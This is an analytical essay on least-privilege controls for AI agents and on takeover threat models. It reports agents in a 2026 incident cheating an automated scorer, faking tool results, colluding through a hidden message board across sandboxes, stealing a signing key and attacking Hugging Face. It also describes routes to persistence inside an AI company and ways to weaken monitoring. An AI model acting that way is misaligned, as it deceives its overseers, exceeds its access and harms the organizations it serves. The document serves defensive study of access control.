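Suppose Maria can read every hotel's invoices and issue refunds, while the support agent can read invoices and old tickets. Maria asks the agent to look into one hotel's complaint. The agent gets only the permission they share, which is reading invoices, and the context limits it to that hotel's invoices until the ticket closes.

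If access didn't depend on the user's permissions, a junior employee could ask an agent with broad access for records the employee isn't allowed to open. If it didn't depend on the agent's permissions, the agent would have all of its user's access, which is extensive when the user is an administrator.

The rule is harder to apply when several people share an agent. Silverlock describes a team in which Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent uses Alice's data to answer Bob, it leaks the figures. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely deployed system that fully solves this.

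### When one agent gives work to another

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the delegated part of the work needs. If P₁ is the first agent's set of permissions, P₂ the second's and so on, then

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ ⊇ …

For example, the hotel agent might ask another agent to translate a complaint. The translator would get the text of the complaint but no access to invoices, so an attacker who took over the translator would gain little. Tomašev and colleagues also want rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of whom to trust with it. If a monitor detects suspicious behavior, the system should cancel every token in the delegation chain.

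Ordinary access tokens are poorly suited to this. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it and that every further handoff needs another token nested inside. They propose keeping a live graph of who has delegated to whom. An agent can open a file only if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that file, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. The system checks this at each request, so deleting one link cuts off any agent whose access depended on it. A delegation can also expire after an hour, apply only inside the company's network, or allow a fixed number of further handoffs.

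Someone still has to decide which permissions count as narrower. Access to a subfolder is clearly narrower than access to the folder that contains it, but it is harder to say whether permission to edit proposals is narrower than permission to approve budgets. Ibrahim and Li leave that decision to whoever writes the policy. They also assume that one trusted system records every delegation, which is more realistic within a company than between companies.

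Narrowing access limits what each agent can do, but it doesn't reveal a harmful goal that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. Tomašev and colleagues also raise this risk.

### A test of task-scoped permissions

Noyan measured how well software can choose permissions from the text of a task. The dataset contained 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100.

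Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 held 31 points. The main result is the share of those 31 points that each method withheld.

| Method | Risk points withheld |
|---|---|
| Limits for each department's role | 27.9% |
| Permissions chosen by the small model | 84.2% |
| Both | 84.4% |
| Both, plus rules against dangerous combinations | 84.4% |

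The 84.4% reduction overstates the method's benefit because it is measured against an agent with every permission in the company. Compared with role limits, which are closer to what companies do, the reduction is 78%. The score also rises when the system withholds permissions a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Combining the model with role limits denied 23% of tasks at least one permission they needed, though with only 100 test requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

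A model that assigns permissions can grant too much or too little, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. At the settings Noyan used to compare models, the small model granted something unnecessary in 23% of tasks and withheld something necessary in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that saw only six examples, granted something unnecessary in 42% and withheld something necessary in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for real use should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and that, on average across the 15 types, at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions.

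In Noyan's figures, nearly 90% of the risk remaining under the small model came from permissions that the tasks required. Agents held an average of about 4.9 of the 31 points, and only about 0.5 of those were unnecessary. A more accurate model could not remove the rest without making the tasks fail. More finely divided permissions might help. A single permission to read the database, which covered both sensitive and harmless data, caused 34% of the unnecessary risk.

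The rules against dangerous combinations were meant as a backstop. One prevented most departments from both reading the database and making web requests. The rules never took effect when the small model was granting permissions, because it didn't grant the forbidden pairs. When Noyan removed the model and relied on role limits, the rules cut risk by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair would have let nearly all of those tasks through, but Noyan hasn't tested that version.

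All the requests were harmless, and the same six departments supplied the training and test data. Noyan warns that an attacker who can change the description of a task can get the model to grant too much access. Real requests may also be vaguer than the invented ones. A request like "Sort out this hotel's problem" gives software little information for deciding what access to grant.

The small model did about as well overall as Claude Haiku, which is encouraging for oversight. Noyan argues that the model doesn't need to improve as the agents it limits become more capable, because it judges the user's request rather than the agent's behavior.

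### Making extra access expensive

Parkinson and colleagues seek a compromise between broad and narrow grants of access. With a common type of GitHub token, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, although summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of them. But if the user's next task is to fix a bug, a read-only token is too narrow.

Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, within an envelope that its owner sets. The organization's security staff also set a ceiling, a list of combinations that no agent may hold. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the cost per minute is

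cost = s × Σ hᵢwᵢ

The sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h increases when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s increases as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, and equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination already present.

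The main forbidden combination is exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. The value of s is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two. The system always refuses the third. An agent that has read sensitive data counts as having access to it until the system clears the agent's entire working memory.

In their example, an agent has to repair a public project. If it reads the code for six minutes, then borrows write permission for another six and returns both permissions, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In another example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories but doesn't have enough units left for a ninth, and the ceiling blocks publication. Both examples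 are simulations with illustrative numbers.

The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but reading a file takes seconds. At the example's settings, an agent that gained access to one private repository an hour and gave it up promptly could go through all 48 in two days without exhausting its budget. The ceiling would still stop it from publishing what it had read in that session. Parkinson and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest requiring separate approval for irreversible actions.

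Their guarantees also assume that an agent can act only through the component that issues credentials. An agent that found a password in an old ticket could bypass that component and use the password without paying. Nobody has tested whether agents would respond to the prices, but the earlier experiment, in which labels on tools roughly halved over-privileged choices, suggests that some would.

### Layers around critical equipment

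Malik and colleagues describe a system that Microsoft already uses for agents working on network equipment in hundreds of data centers. Each request passes through five layers, which check the following:

- whether the user or agent may use the platform at all
- which tools it may use
- which functions of each tool
- which values it may enter, such as the names of permitted environments
- the circumstances, such as an active incident and a maximum of ten devices

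Any layer can block the request. A limit like the last one would have stopped the reported command to wipe nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, unless the intruder could also change the limit.

Agents can't change core network systems directly. They pass the work to a playbook, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written and tested, and they can't start the multi-person approval process for high-risk changes. But an agent that misreads a problem can still choose the wrong playbook. Parisel's graph measures this kind of influence.

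Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in eight months of use by more than 20 agents. The system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts it detected and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, which they attribute to agents imagining abilities they didn't have.

These are a company's figures about its own system. "Unauthorized" here means against the company's policies, so a damaging change through an approved playbook wouldn't count. The workload is also unclear. The summary gives thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks, but the results list 450 a day by agents and only 1,474 playbook runs in the whole measurement period. Agents are read-only in one table but can write to some less critical systems in another.

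### What each design closes and leaves open

| Design | What it closes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions chosen from the task (Noyan) | Most access the task doesn't need | Harmful use of needed permissions; altered task descriptions |
| Short-lived credentials and a ratchet (Silverlock) | Reuse of a copied credential; most ways to send data out after a sensitive read | Compromised approved destinations; traffic that avoids the checkpoints |
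| Live delegation graph (Ibrahim and Li) | Agents that inherit all of a user's access | Mistakes about which permissions are narrower; influence through ordinary messages |
| Elastic least privilege (Parkinson and colleagues) | Large or long-lasting extra access; listed combinations | Quick misuse; unlisted combinations; credentials from elsewhere |
| Five layers and playbooks (Malik and colleagues) | Direct changes to core systems | The wrong playbook; policies written by teams without security expertise |

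None of these designs removes the passwords and keys that people have already left in files. Temporary access keeps an agent's own credentials from adding to them, and narrower read access makes the old ones harder to find, but the old ones still work until their owners cancel them. A company would also have to replace the long-lived keys of its staff and ordinary programs. The connector key at Hugging Face belonged to an internal tool, so rules for agents alone might not have covered it.

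Harm can also build up across tasks, because a credential's effects outlast it. The office agent with four harmless permissions could have read the recovery phrase on Monday, added itself to the project group on Tuesday and edited the report on Wednesday. Each step could have been a reasonable task with a credential that expired that evening. On Thursday the agent would still be in the group and, if it had a long-term memory, would still know the phrase. Reviews of single permissions miss such combinations, and reviews of single tasks can too. Clearing an agent's memory after each task and making changes like group membership expire would help, but agents that remember earlier work are more useful.

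The system that issues credentials becomes part of the control plane, so a flaw in it can undo all of these access limits. At OpenAI, agents stole a package server's signing key and forged an administrator's token. An agent that did the same to a credential broker could give itself any permission the broker can grant. Silverlock proposes that the harness and the network enforce limits separately, but both rely on the same record of what a task may do. If that record becomes unavailable, the system has to refuse every request.

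Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires, so a broad task can still require broad access. An agent that reads one hotel's invoices needs very little, but one responsible for keeping the booking service online all year might legitimately need most of an administrator's access. Replacing roles with task-scoped permissions therefore helps most with short, well-defined jobs and would help least with long, open-ended ones, where an agent has the most reason to keep access.

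If every permission were equally likely to open another system, the 78% reduction in Noyan's test would turn an *m* of 4 into about 0.9, and chains of access would tend to die out. But in real companies a few permissions matter far more than the rest, and an agent that finds a stray credential can use it without being granted a permission. These designs could therefore make a large difference, but the calculation doesn't show that they do.

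### Who uses these controls?

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many companies give their agents task-scoped or just-in-time credentials. The most quoted figures come from IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which found that 97% of organizations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* adds that only 13% of organizations had reported such a breach. IBM studied 600 organizations, so the 97% is a share of roughly 78.

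The figure for 2026 was 92%, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026). With groups this small, the drop from 97% could be chance. Neither percentage shows that missing controls caused the incidents, since both leave out organizations that had no incidents. "Access controls" might also refer to who could use a chatbot, not to what an agent could do. The newer study covers incidents from March 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), so it misses most of the agent intrusions that came to light in 2026.

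IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends tightly scoped permissions for agents, enforced while they run. IBM sells security software, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, gives similar advice. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting agents to the actions and resources they strictly need, though it lists "adaptive least privilege", which grants permissions for one task and then withdraws them, as an open research question.

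Official standards are at an early stage. NIST's concept paper on agent identity doesn't prescribe a method for applying least privilege to agents. OpenAI points to the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST runs with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to a draft internet standard for agent authentication that has no official standing. Silverlock notes that standards already exist for exchanging a broad token for a narrower one and for tying a token to a key. None of these standards covers task templates or removing permissions during a task. A company can build a system from these parts, but auditors have no agreed standard for judging the whole system.

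### Lost usefulness and the pressure to widen access

Tight limits are most annoying for routine work. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from its user's inbox and would need the same permissions again each morning. Under the elastic proposal, an agent that has read private code and untrusted text can't publish anything in the same session, so a developer who wants to move private code into a public project needs an exception. Microsoft's agents can act only while the person who delegated the work has an active session, which is a problem when equipment fails at night.

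Blocked tasks also create work for people. If the booking company gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day and 23% lacked a permission, as in Noyan's test, staff would have 230 permission requests to answer. At two minutes each, that would take one person nearly eight hours. People who answer that many requests tend to stop reading them.

Others avoid the controls altogether. OpenAI warns that users may switch to less governed tools when controls obstruct legitimate work. The employee who created a token for the documentation platform did something similar.

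Faster decisions can relieve some of this pressure, because people have less reason to look for a way around the rules when they get an answer about a permission the same day instead of waiting a week. When Microsoft let the teams that own each tool write its access rules, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, according to Malik and colleagues.

Software can also suggest permission changes based on logs of what agents used and what the system refused, but these logs are easy to misread. Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and that a permission unused for months may be essential in an emergency. Parkinson and colleagues worry that an owner might approve many additions that are each reasonable but together give the agent far too much access.

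OpenAI advises companies to document how wider access could fail or be abused before they approve it, and to check that monitoring and recovery still work. Silverlock's design applies approved changes only to future tasks, so an agent can't widen its own access mid-task. But an owner who sees many blocked tasks can still widen the template for later ones.

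## Would control of many organizations amount to strategic control?

Control is strategic when its holder can decide what a whole society does, even against organized opposition. If the limits on access failed and agents gained control of many companies at once, they would still face governments, armies, courts and millions of people who can refuse to cooperate. Agents that controlled a thousand hotels, for example, would cause a great deal of trouble without coming close to strategic control.

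### What the main accounts of takeover need

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out one of the best-known arguments in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people and resources would let them do. He breaks the risk by 2070 into six steps and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened:

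1. People are able to build such systems (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
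6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Skeptics about access mainly dispute step 5 of Carlsmith's argument, that AI power-seeking would scale until it permanently disempowered humanity. Carlsmith also thought this step less likely than not, even after a trillion dollars of damage. His argument requires people to deploy these systems, but it doesn't depend on any one route from deployment to power.

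Holden Karnofsky sets motives aside and asks whether AI systems could win if they tried. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that systems with roughly human abilities arrive around 2036 and coordinate against people. Training the first one might take 10³⁰ calculations, and running a copy might take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained it could therefore supply

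10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

In Karnofsky's account, AI systems get most of their access from people, who put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. The systems would also need somewhere to run that people can't shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. He concedes that if the systems had no such base, people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He also considers a world with few AI systems, in which a single one hacks into enough servers to copy itself, then earns money to rent more.

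*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose influence, even if each replacement made sense to whoever approved it. Changes in one area also affect others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. This scenario requires only access that organizations grant willingly, not an attack or an agent that exceeds its scope.

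In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that agents as misaligned as those at Hugging Face but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, such agents might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Most of this access would therefore be stolen.

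Amodei wrote in September 2026, so his period runs from March to September 2027. He gives no probability and doesn't describe the steps. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than Carlsmith's trillion. That would score about 77 to 81 on Stix and colleagues' scale, which is Bounded loss of control, though Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

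### Resources, machinery and human resistance

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the policy research organization RAND, examines how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or malicious geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND found that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. It is difficult partly because people are numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive.

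According to Vermeer and colleagues, to create an extinction threat, an AI system would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people's help or avoid their notice, and keep operating without people to maintain it. The Sociable reports RAND's warning that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it decision-making powers and enough access to critical systems.

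Takeover would not require killing everyone, and a system that wanted control would have good reason to keep electricians and chip makers alive. RAND's findings about how hard it is to kill the last survivors therefore have little bearing on takeover. The need for physical systems and maintenance matters more, because somebody has to supply power and replace failed parts in any data center where the system runs.

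Security specialists raised similar doubts about Amodei's botnet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can cut them off, and if they use an open model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

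Lee's objection is weaker if only a few agents are needed. Models could find the flaws and write the software, and ordinary programs could then run on the hijacked machines, as the script that checked for new instructions did at Hugging Face. The objection also depends on the provider being able to tell which of its agents to cut off. OpenAI needed nearly a week to find one remaining version of the model family it was trying to stop.

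Other specialists thought serious damage was already possible. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. His claim is compatible with Dhamani's view, since a swarm could disrupt much of the internet without controlling it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios lists abilities that these systems would need to improve greatly, including long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out before the summer's incidents, in which AI systems were better at gaining access than many people expected but showed little resistance to shutdown.

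### Ten thousand organizations

A simple calculation helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose 10,000 organizations each give an agent one narrow grant. In 1% of them the grant grows into control of the whole organization, and 5% of those takeovers survive the response:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

If responders are overloaded and half of the takeovers survive, 50 remain. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

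A shortage of specialists could raise the share of takeovers that survive from 5% to 50%. Suppose that 5% of takeovers survive when an outside team helps the victim and 95% survive when none does. If teams can help only 50 victims at a time and 100 need them, about 2.5 takeovers survive among the victims that get help and 47.5 among those that don't, for a total of 50. If 1,000 organizations need help, about 905 takeovers survive, so ten times as many victims lead to about 18 times as many surviving takeovers.

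The number of grants also matters, because a large company might have many agents. If each organization gave out 20 grants, and each grant had an independent 1% chance of growing, about 18% of organizations would lose control. Out of 10,000 organizations, that is roughly 1,820, compared with 100 if each gave out only one grant.

An average of five surviving takeovers can hide the most important cases. If each takeover succeeds or fails independently, the original figures give between 1 and 10 survivors about 98% of the time, and 50 would be practically impossible. If all 100 takeovers instead depend on the same flaw, and responders have a 95% chance of closing it everywhere, the average is still five, but either none survive or all 100 do. Similarly, the 1% could mean that about 100 agents each succeed separately, or that there is a 1% chance of a flaw like the one in Entra opening all 10,000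 organizations at once.

Shared systems can also help defenders. Microsoft closed the Entra flaw for every customer with one fix, whereas 100 unrelated takeovers would have needed 100 separate investigations. Sharing a system makes both a very bad outcome and a quick recovery more likely, and which one happens depends on whether the system's owner still controls it.

Takeovers that survive the first response may not last either. Suppose responders recover a share *e* of the remaining organizations each month, and each organization the agents hold lets them into *b* new ones. The number they hold changes like this:

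next month's number = this month's number × (1 − *e* + *b*)

If *e* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the number of organizations the agents hold falls from 50 to about six in half a year. If *b* is 0.6 instead, it grows from 50 to about 157 in a year. Over time, whether *b* is larger than *e* matters more than how many organizations the agents hold at the start.

### How 1,200 isolated agents worked together

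The calculation so far assumes that agents in different organizations don't help one another. The best evidence on whether separate agents can combine what they have comes from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

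OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox to keep them apart. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), one agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up the message board on the package server on July 8. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and files.

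The agents first shared knowledge, and within four hours they had worked out how the test generated its hidden flags, which gave them a cheat that worked on every task. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated, so they started long projects to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their own runs to trigger traps that would send information about the scorer back to the board, which would have gained them nothing if they had been acting alone.

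They also divided up the work. One agent with a larger budget than most issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those posted while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Shivam reports that nine agents in a sample of 30 had work that traced back to this one.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the same pattern with access. Within hours after one agent designed the malicious dataset, hundreds of agents were using the method to obtain data and look for deeper access. The most common reason they gave for joining was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

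A small calculation shows why a shared channel makes so much difference. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a useful credential. If the agents are isolated, each has only that chance of using one. If 1,200 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one finds a credential is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and then all of them can use it. In the terms of the reach calculation, isolated agents have many separate sets of access, each of which grows alone. The message board merged those sets, so that a credential from one agent could combine with a technique from another.

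InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) concludes that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the board contributed. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, so the investigators couldn't run it again without the board.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can pool what they find, but weaker evidence about support agents at a thousand different companies. OpenAI's agents worked in one company with nearly identical starting access, on a test where they had been told to hack. They used the same package server and worried about the same scorer. Agents that answer hotel complaints and agents that write payroll software have no shared problem to solve. Even among OpenAI's agents, one recognized the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and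 refused to take part.

Lack of a communication channel would be a weaker barrier. Agents have left messages for each other in folder names, on a neglected wiki and in public datasets, and any agent with internet access could read the wiki and the datasets. In AISI's live test, one developer's model used a token that another developer's agent had left in public, though the two had not coordinated.

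The investigation covered mostly one week, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. To read the records, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out a small part of the activity under investigation. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators' admission in their report that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

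Those weaknesses matter most for findings about intentions. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and both they and the model could have missed more careful ones. The number of agents and messages is much less open to doubt.

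### Which organizations matter

Five surviving takeovers could mean control of five hotels or of five companies that many others depend on. Suppose ten of the 10,000 organizations are major suppliers that can each change the systems of a thousand others. If agents end up in control of five organizations at random, the chance that at least one is a major supplier is about 0.5%. With 50 organizations, it is about 5%. But intruders choose their targets, as the SolarWinds spies did, so the chance could be higher. A large supplier probably also runs more agents than a hotel, which would raise its risk, but it probably has better security, which would lower it.

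An AI company might matter even more than a supplier of ordinary software. According to Mother Jones, Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer quotes a fuller argument, apparently also hers, that another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside the AI company, and that they would probably be able to do so in about six months. They could then recruit future, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring.

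This route needs deep access to one organization instead of shallow access to thousands. It gets around Lee's objection, because the company would be paying for the computers. It could also weaken other organizations' responses to attacks, since companies increasingly use AI models to investigate them. Hugging Face needed a model to decode its intruders' activity, and METR's investigators needed one to read the transcripts.

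Cotra's percentage is a judgment about how willing agents have become to act together, and she doesn't claim that they hold half the access a takeover would need. Nobody can check it against a real takeover, because none has happened. OpenAI removed the agents' message board, rebuilt the affected systems and withdrew the main model, which also shows that an AI company can still act against its own agents. But those agents weren't trying to stay hidden for months.

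### Disruption, leverage and lasting control

The three tests give different results for the situations discussed so far.

| Situation | Breadth | Persistence | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary companies | Small | Assumed in the calculation | Low, because competitors can do the work |
| A few major software suppliers | Very large | Doubtful, because suppliers and customers can cut the connection | High for days or weeks |
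| A botnet of hijacked devices | Very large but shallow | Partial, because owners can disconnect devices but rarely all do | Mainly the threat of outages |
| A hidden presence in an AI company | One organization at first, then wherever its models work | Unknown | Possibly very high |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Nearly all of society | Untested, because few people want to end it | High, but with no single holder |

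Disruption is the easiest outcome to achieve because it requires only brief access to many organizations. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused it without an attacker. In November 2026, separate faults disrupted Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was 98% certain these were not cyberattacks but said an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence. The investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. When several failures happen at once, officials may need days to learn whether an attacker is involved, which would give a real attacker more time.

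Bargaining leverage needs more than the ability to break things. The holder has to be able to stop the harm, and the victim has to believe that it will. If refusing costs the victim *d* dollars a day for *T* days, and the holder keeps its word with probability *q*, giving in to a demand that costs *D* looks worthwhile when

*D* < *q* × *d* × *T*

Suppose a region's only payment system is down, the region loses $100 million a day, and rebuilding would take ten days. If officials think there is an even chance that the attacker would restore the system once its demand was met, they might accept a demand that costs up to $500 million. If they could rebuild in one day, the limit would fall to $50 million. Backups and manual procedures therefore reduce the attacker's leverage even when they don't prevent the attack. If many organizations were attacked at once, they would all take longer to rebuild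 because they would compete for the same specialists.

An AI system might demand something other than money, such as more computing power or a promise not to shut it down. Governments would then have to consider that giving in would strengthen it for the next demand, so *D* could be enormous. Karnofsky imagines a base with enough destructive potential that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. That would require weapons or human allies, and control of office systems doesn't directly provide either.

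Lasting control is the hardest kind to gain by force. Police in several countries took over the servers of the criminal botnet Emotet in January 2021 and removed the program from infected computers that April, but its operators had rebuilt it by November. The operators were people with homes and bank accounts, and police could not arrest all of them. A swarm of agents that lost its servers would need another copy of itself elsewhere and a way to pay for running it. In no known incident have agents acquired such a base and held it while people tried to take it away.

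Karnofsky argues that people might not act in time. He compares the situation to civil wars, which can start quickly once rebels see a chance of success, even when there are warning signs. In his scenario, the agents would mostly behave well until they could act together. The comparison assumes that agents across many companies share a goal and can recognize the right moment to act. METR's findings make coordination more plausible, but the agents it studied were trying to pass a test that ended within days, and they left a large written record of their plans.

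Kulveit and colleagues describe how lasting control could arise without anyone fighting for it. If a country's companies and ministries come to depend on AI systems, people may keep them running because stopping would be too disruptive. There might be no single controller and no shared plan, and each organization could still revoke any one agent's access. But it could not replace all its agents at once if the people who used to do the work had left and its suppliers depended on the same systems. Governments could measure this dependence by testing how long hospitals, payments and food deliveries would keep going with the agents switched off. No such test seems to have been published.
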